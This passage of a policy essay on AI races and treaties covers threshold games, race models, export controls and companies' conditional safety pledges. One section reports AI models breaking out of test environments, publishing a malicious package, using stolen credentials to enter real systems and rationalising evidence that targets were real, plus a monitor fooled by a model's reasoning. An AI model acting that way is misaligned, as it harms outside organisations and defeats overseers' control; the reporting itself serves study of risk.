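The same calculation shows how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, holding back one chip at the top of the range costs a member 15/*R* euros on average and saves 0.95 euros. Contributing it is worthwhile only if *R* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges, some wider and some narrower than this, with ten groups for each.

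| Threshold | Groups out of ten that were certain to avert disaster | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The sharp change came between the second and third rows, where the theory had predicted it.

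In an earlier theoretical paper, Barrett wrote that in favourable conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Even then, the margin for error can be small. In both groups that failed when the threshold was known, one member had bought far fewer chips than promised. Each group had aimed for the exact number it needed, so one broken pledge was enough to make it fail.

### From poker chips to AI

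The students did not know that the experiment was about climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the results apply to other dangers with a trigger point. AI may be one of them. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developers could lose control of it, or whether there is one such point. It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a threshold that its own developer set. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. After seeing extensive private data, the independent evaluation organisation METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

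Cooperation on AI looks harder than the game in other ways. No student gained from another's loss, but a state that exceeds a limit may also get ahead of its rival. A generous student could make up for a selfish one, whereas extra caution in one country cannot offset recklessness in another if a single model can cause a catastrophe.

The game may also make cooperation look harder than it is. Its ten players were strangers who played a single round, while the United States and China have years to talk and can respond to each other's actions. Cooperation can also withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. With a threshold between 100 and 200, full cooperation would have been stable if the loss had been €95 instead of €15. An AI catastrophe might be far worse, relative to what countries would give up to prevent it, than any loss students could face in a laboratory. But this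 helps only if leaders believe in the danger, which many dispute, and restraint would also require them to give up more than the students did.

The failure rates from Magdeburg are therefore weak evidence about the odds of an AI treaty. The mechanism is more useful, because it explains how governments could sincerely agree that a disaster is possible and still do too little to prevent it. It also suggests that research into where the danger begins could help diplomacy if it narrows the uncertainty enough. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings can be wrong and tend to arrive late, when few options remain.

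### Models that broke into real systems

Several possible warnings came in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

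The models were doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

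A further search found a fourth case, from January. The four cases involved four different models, but the same outside partner had built all the tests, so the failures had a common cause and were not independent.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. It revised this view in a fuller assessment in September, concluding that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

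The misconfiguration cannot explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, because the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

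### Warnings or near misses?

These incidents can also support a more reassuring reading. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as containment failures that ordinary cybersecurity can address. In Anthropic's four cases, the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide their actions. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour.

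Developers also learned from what happened. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own problem, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious runs. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the changes the company had made since. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. If such warnings halved each developer's risk every year in the example of five developers, the ten-year risk would fall from 40 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

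The incidents served as warnings, but calling them "contained" is too generous. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August. The damage stayed limited largely because the models were pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor it had since developed would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Learning from failures works only while the failures are small enough to recover from, and a model trying to cause lasting harm might have done damage that could not be undone.

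### A margin that depends on weak models

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

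Even so, the reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating, because a margin that comes from good safeguards can last as models improve, while one that comes from weak models shrinks with every new release. It might also shrink abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

METR estimated the pace of that improvement in November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers'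 models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

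If a dangerous capability had been two years away at the old pace, it would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, one year away at twice the pace and eight months away at three times. Each would leave governments less time to negotiate limits and develop ways to verify them. Safety researchers can use the same AI tools, so their work may speed up too. But METR's estimate is for tasks with clear answers, and predicting whether a model will behave well in untested situations is not such a task.

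## Why a state might break or refuse an agreement

Faster progress would also let a state benefit sooner from breaking an agreement, perhaps before other states could respond. That would weaken the threat of later punishment, which can otherwise persuade states that value the long term to comply.

### When punishment comes too late

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that both the realist and liberal traditions in international relations often base cooperation on reciprocity, in which each side keeps its promises as long as the other does. They warn that reciprocity may fail for AI, because a single violation might make the violator too powerful to punish. Nuclear weapons posed the same problem before any state had them.

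The repeated game described earlier can include this possibility. Let *R* be the payoff per round for cooperating and *T* the payoff for defecting once. Suppose that the other side always notices after one round. By then the defector has won outright with probability *q*, which is worth *W* in every later round. Otherwise it gets the punishment payoff *P*. If *d* is the weight a state puts on the next round, it does at least as well by cooperating when

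*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *d*[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*P*]/(1 − *d*).

If *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, as in the first table, and *W* = 5 and *d* = 0.9, the left side is 30 and the right side is 14 + 36*q*. Cooperation therefore holds only if *q* is at most about 0.44.

In the ordinary repeated game, a patient enough state always keeps the agreement if the other side is sure to notice cheating. Patience helps much less here, because the limit on *q* rises only to 0.5 even for a state that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. A bigger prize lowers the limit. If winning outright were worth 20 per round instead of 5, a 10 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

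Danger has the opposite effect. If winning by racing carries a 50 per cent chance of ruin, and ruin is worth zero, *W* falls to 2.5. The right side can then never exceed 27.5, and cooperation holds for every value of *q*. A 20 per cent chance of ruin would raise the limit only to about 0.59. Leaders act on the risk they believe in, so a government that trusts its own engineers will use a *W* close to 5.

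*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the chance that the first state to defect wins the race that follows, which is similar to *q*. It puts this chance close to 0.5 if the other side detects the violation quickly, because both then start racing at nearly the same time, and much higher if the defector can build a lead in secret. With the numbers above, even 0.5 is slightly too high for cooperation, though a 10 per cent chance of ruin would be enough to restore it.

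*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, argues that time may not make cooperation on AI easier the way it does for other shared problems. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, so the reward for cheating on a fishing quota shrinks as the damage becomes visible. A lead in AI doesn't run out in this way; it may grow with use, and rivals may not be able to see it. The essay concludes that the race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma unless both sides come to believe that a racer would probably lose control of what it built.

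Breaking an agreement would not necessarily give a state a permanent advantage, because the contest may have more than one round. Developers have so far released one model after another, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that rivals often replicate an achievement within months. While that remains true, a state is unlikely to win outright with one violation. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that rivals may stop catching up so quickly once AI systems produce technical insights that build on each other. In that case, an agreement would be easiest to sustain early, before anyone had much to gain by breaking it.

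### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no agreement between them. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

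A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

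The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and replacing a rival's success with its own is worth *se*. On the other side of the ledger, it adds a chance *ε* of disaster in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

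*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and full hostility, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with *µ* = 1.

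| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility and more teams both raise the risk in every column. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will gamble on cutting its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows (the lead divided by *e*), so two teams that know they are level will drop almost all of theirs.

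Extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk. It falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five when skill matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* = 5), hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival's progress can help sustain restraint, which supports the use of inspections, although Armstrong's result about knowledge seems to count against them. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new system. The longer that progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a cheat can build before the other firm responds. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint survives only if this delay is short enough, while at high risk it can survive any delay. The results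 differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by racing. Knowing a rival's position may therefore be dangerous in an open race but essential for keeping an agreement.

### What later models add

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only how much safety to give up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose whether to accelerate development at all. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, extends a race model to dangers that accumulate over time and finds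 that these dangers could also create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. If so, a rival about to lose might start a war, and a rushed system might escape control. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma (another name for an assurance game). *Against racing to AGI* adds that the fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate as to race.

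This reasoning holds only if leaders weigh the dangers calmly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The earlier table of risks a leader would accept shows that this choice can even be rational if losing the race is bad enough.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why rivals race as fast as they do. Each developer wants to win the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take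 69 months, with a risk of about 4 per cent.

If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90 per cent of this difference in risk disappears. That share depends on which cause is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. These inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements, and Gan modelled laboratories, not states. Still, the results suggest that sharing the prize might slow a race more than making each side pay for the damage it risks.

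Restraint by one party achieves much less. When one of Gan's laboratories adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leading firm slows to a safe pace, then races again once its rival, which has raced throughout, catches up. This leaves the leader only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had kept racing, but the difference is enough to make it race.

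In Gan's model, laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Sharing findings is different from only knowing a rival's position. The physicist Niels Bohr had a similar hope in the 1940s, when he urged Franklin Roosevelt to share nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union in exchange for an "open world". But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that some AI discoveries might let a single person cause mass destruction, and publishing those would help everyone who wanted to misuse them.

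### Leaders and laggards

How far one state leads the other affects which of them will refuse an agreement. Suppose again that the winner takes everything and that both states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. Under the formulas by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states will each pause if the other does. But if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause whatever the other does, while the laggard will race. The laggard would join a pause only if a catastrophe were at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

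Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the leading state to be the most reluctant to accept limits, because limits tend to narrow its advantage and states hesitate to give one up. Leaders may also overestimate how long their advantage will last. For example, President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had explained why it soon would.

The disagreement comes from different definitions of restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause leaves the leader as likely to win as before, so the leader gives up little. Under a common ceiling on training runs, the laggard could keep working until it caught up. The laggard therefore gives up more under a pause, and the leader gives up more under a ceiling. Either would be easier to negotiate while neither side was sure of winning, since a state that might lose has more reason to want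 a limit on the contest.

### Would open societies comply and closed ones cheat?

In these models, states differ only in their capabilities. Koonin thinks political systems matter too. His argument begins with self-interest: "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". His example is the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements. Governments withdrew, revised their targets or reported compliance while emissions kept rising, because the costs fell immediately on identifiable domestic groups and the benefits were distant and shared with free riders. Limits on AI would also reduce a state's military power, and Koonin expects the temptation to defect to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war.

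He also argues that democracies with open research and the rule of law would genuinely comply, and others could see that they did, while compliance would be "optional" for authoritarian states with opaque research programmes. An agreement would therefore restrain the democracies but not the states that worry him most.

The history of biological weapons supports him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then violated it with a large secret programme. Such a programme would probably have been harder to hide in a country with a free press and independent courts.

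But democracies also abandon agreements when they have more to lose by staying in them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, once the technology began to look viable. Chatham House, a think tank in London, adds American withdrawals from climate accords, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization. Koonin's own climate example also supports this, since Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement.

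Koonin's claim is strongest when a state leaves an agreement openly rather than cheating in secret. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the missile treaty, so Russia had time to respond. Notice might be less useful with AI, because a state could stay within the rules while it built data centres and trained staff, then withdraw and use them all at once. Its partners might have very little time to respond, even though it had not violated the agreement.

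Open societies also keep some of their work secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that national rules are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and that some rules exempt them. For example, a law may ban research on biological weapons unless the government is using it to develop countermeasures. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that outsiders would see everything in an American military laboratory.

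Closed states keep agreements that suit them. The Soviet Union worked with the United States to uphold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two also agreed to limit their deployed warheads. This was easier because each could already retaliate after a surprise attack and gained little from one more warhead.

This record cannot show how either kind of state would behave under a limit on AI that required a major sacrifice, because states mostly sign agreements they can keep without giving up much. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, partly because its members did not regard a violation as a critical threat. Soviet cheating therefore shows how a closed state behaved without inspections. Much of the asymmetry Koonin describes depends on his further claim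 that compliance in such states could not be verified, so good inspections would reduce that asymmetry.

The United States and China may both prefer to refuse an agreement rather than sign one and cheat. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement, because most of the biggest companies are American and Washington can regulate them itself. It says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Greater trust in the other side's promises would not remove either objection.

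The US government has been reluctant to regulate AI even at home. Koonin recounts that the president withdrew an ambitious draft executive order on frontier AI, saying he did not want to hinder American leadership. The scaled-back order he issued in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with federal evaluators, and no part of the order may be read as allowing compulsory licensing.

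### Is there really a race?

Much of the case against cooperation rests on the assumption that the United States and China are racing towards the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that this race is partly rhetoric. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners and governments to see each other as enemies.

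The official aims of the two governments overlap but differ. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stresses national leadership in AI. China's State Council also sought leadership when it set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. A government can pursue all of these aims without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

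In September 2025, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly before a public statement called for a ban on it. Roussel and colleagues report that opponents of the ban cited the announcement as proof that a pause would help China. Chatham House puts China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The figures may cover different kinds of spending, but both are large enough that it is hard to argue that only one country is competing.

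In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best that American companies had released. The true gap was uncertain because the leading laboratories also had stronger models that they had not released. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which fits poorly with an attempt to monopolise the technology. However, a company that is behind may publish its weights to win users, and could stop if it took the lead.

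The evidence is therefore stronger for competition over technology and markets than for a race by both governments to a decisive lead. Perry World House nevertheless expects the race to intensify as part of the wider rivalry between the two countries. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, observes that in the claim "if we don't build it, they will", "they" may mean Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. Because this argument for racing can be made about any opponent, it provides little evidence about what China is doing.

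Even so, governments that mistakenly believe they are in a race can start one. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that claims about the prize need not be true to have this effect, as long as they convince the people who decide whether to build. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, though, diplomacy is easier than it would be in a true prisoner's dilemma. A government that learned its rival was not seeking a decisive lead would have less to fear from restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by defecting.

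### Export controls

Trade restrictions are harder to dismiss as rhetoric. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It can do this because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and chipmakers elsewhere depend on American design software that they could lose if they broke the rules. The controls don't block all access, however. Koonin points out that states have evaded earlier export controls by buying through third countries or developing the technology themselves. Washington tightened its chip restrictions before the November 2026 summit.

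On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

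Such controls can make an agreement easier or harder to keep. Suppose that each country would have a 40 per cent chance of winning outright if it broke an agreement. With the numbers used earlier, a country complies if that chance is below 44 per cent, so both would comply. If chip restrictions cut China's chance to 20 per cent and raised the American chance to 60, China would have even less reason to cheat, but the United States would be tempted to. Controls also raise hostility, which makes every race in Armstrong's model more dangerous, and they give the weaker side a reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually be harder for outsiders to count.

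Export controls on chips may still be useful in negotiations. A government can relax them in return for a limit on training and restore them if China breaks the limit. This would deter China only while it still needed imported chips, so the threat would weaken as China's own chip industry improved.

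## Why companies might break or weaken commitments

Export controls work only if private chipmakers turn customers away, and a limit on frontier training would depend on private companies even more. Governments would sign the agreement, but it would mostly be up to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and a few other companies to comply with it. A government could intend to keep its promise and still fail because its companies had other interests.

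### What a company stands to gain

Suppose that a company could earn $2 billion by breaking a limit, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the company's gain. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and it still expects to profit. Full legal liability would not change this, because the company could not pay for most of the damage.

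Such violations could wreck an agreement between two sincere governments. If each country has five frontier developers, and each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the limit in any year, at least one of the ten will break it in about 40 per cent of years. The other government would then have to work out whether its rival had ordered the violation, ignored it or missed it.

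Breaking a commitment can cut a company's costs as well as raise its revenue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. A rival with the same chips and no such monitoring could do about a fifth more work. It might also release its next model first and win customers whose payments help fund the following model.

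Investors add to the pressure, because they pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives, and the costs continue during a pause. A company can partly shield its managers from shareholders. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, for example, describes a trust that elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. But the company still has to raise money for its next training run, and investors may prefer a rival that promises faster growth.

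Employees push companies both to speed up and to slow down. Some researchers would leave a company that paused so they could work on stronger models elsewhere, while others resign from companies they think are moving too fast. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the reasons OpenAI considered slowing down in September.

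Staff also make cheating harder to hide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees see the company's risk reports without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. This protection depends on the company's willingness to keep it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

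A company can also lobby against a rule, which is legal and often cheaper than breaking it. But companies do not always lobby for weaker rules. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Anthropic lists policy advocacy as one way to promote precautions that it will not promise to take alone. Foreign negotiators would struggle to tell whether such support was sincere or self-interested, particularly if the government they were negotiating with relied on the same company for technical advice.

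### Competitor clauses

Frontier developers already publish voluntary safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. An exception in one policy can therefore matter well beyond the company that wrote it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do.

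The most explicit clause is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 but still used it on 1 September to classify GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

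Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates the precautions it expects to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list for the whole industry. Of the second list it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay its most capable models in two situations:

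- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close rival whose safeguards are weak or impossible for outsiders to judge, even though a race is likely to produce close rivals with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

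The gap may already matter. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The first promise probably does not apply because OpenAI is close behind. The second depends on evidence about rivals' safety that Anthropic may not have.

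OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about their rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has gone ahead without them. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it can establish that its rivals are far behind or safe. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so this difference could matter more than the wording of any particular safeguard.

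Google DeepMind's position is looser than OpenAI's. In February 2025, it called it vital that all frontier developers work together towards stronger security (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the framework it published at the time, it warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's. Google updated the framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version's higher security standard but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders might therefore not find out if Google relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

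### Prudence or defection?

Anthropic argues that its approach is prudent. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Another argument is that only a conditional promise can reward rivals for restraint.

That second argument would be stronger if the companies had made a joint promise, because a company that relaxed its safeguards only after a rival broke the promise would be enforcing it. Without a joint promise, the clauses let a company relax its safeguards in response to ordinary competition, and each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

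Small exceptions can also add up. If one reckless release creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a second company might decide that adding one more percentage point would not matter much. If five companies reasoned this way, the risk would rise to about 15 per cent. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would prevent safeguards from spiralling below the level of the least careful company, but it would still let OpenAI fall almost to that level.

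Whether it is prudent to relax a safeguard depends on what the safeguard does. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a dangerous task, refusing the same request protects few people. But a company that stops its own model from escaping during a test prevents harm however reckless its rivals are. Dropping that precaution because one competitor had dropped it, while others still bore the burden, would be defection. OpenAI's condition about overall risk comes close to making this distinction, but OpenAI alone would decide which kind of safeguard it was relaxing.

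Law can limit how far a company weakens its commitments. OpenAI has a separate framework for its obligations under Californian and European rules, and it says some of its voluntary practices go beyond them. A competitor clause in a voluntary policy does not exempt a company from the law, so the law could set a minimum if the penalties for breaking it are large enough.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

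A simple model gives an answer. An honest developer pays a compliance cost *C*, and regulators penalise it by mistake with probability *p*<sub>honest</sub>. A cheat avoids *C* and gains *G*, but spends *H* on hiding the violation and faces the penalty with probability *p*<sub>cheat</sub>. If the penalty is *F*, a developer does better by following the rules when

(*p*<sub>cheat</sub> − *p*<sub>honest</sub>) × *F* > *G* + *C* − *H*.

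Suppose that releasing a model early would earn an extra $45 million, skipping the required safeguards would save $15 million, and hiding the violation would cost $10 million. The right side is then $50 million. If regulators penalise half of all cheats and 1 per cent of honest companies, *F* must exceed $50 million divided by 0.49, or about $102 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Even a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. With the same chances of a penalty, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $490,000.

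The fine may still be large enough to enforce some of the act's requirements, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident, because companies can meet them at little cost. But it would be far too small to enforce a treaty that delayed a valuable new model.

Larger fines would deter more cheating, but they also make honest companies more reluctant to take part, because regulators sometimes penalise the wrong company. Suppose that taking part is worth $10 million more to an honest company than compliance costs it. This is the range of fines that would work:

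| Chance of penalising an honest company | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine an honest company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $102 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | $111 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $125 million | $100 million |

In the last row, no fine achieves both aims. A company cannot simply opt out of a national law, though it may be able to move, so the problem is more serious for a voluntary scheme among companies or for a government deciding whether to join a treaty. Better detection deters cheats without frightening honest members.

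A company's gain from joining also depends on how many rivals take part. Suppose membership is worth nothing if no other developer is covered, $50 million if all are, and a proportional amount in between. With a $102 million fine and a 1 per cent error rate, an honest company would gain from joining only if the scheme covered more than about 32 per cent of the industry. This gives competitor clauses some economic logic, since a promise that is too expensive when few rivals are bound can be worth making when most are.

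### Customers, contracts and reputation

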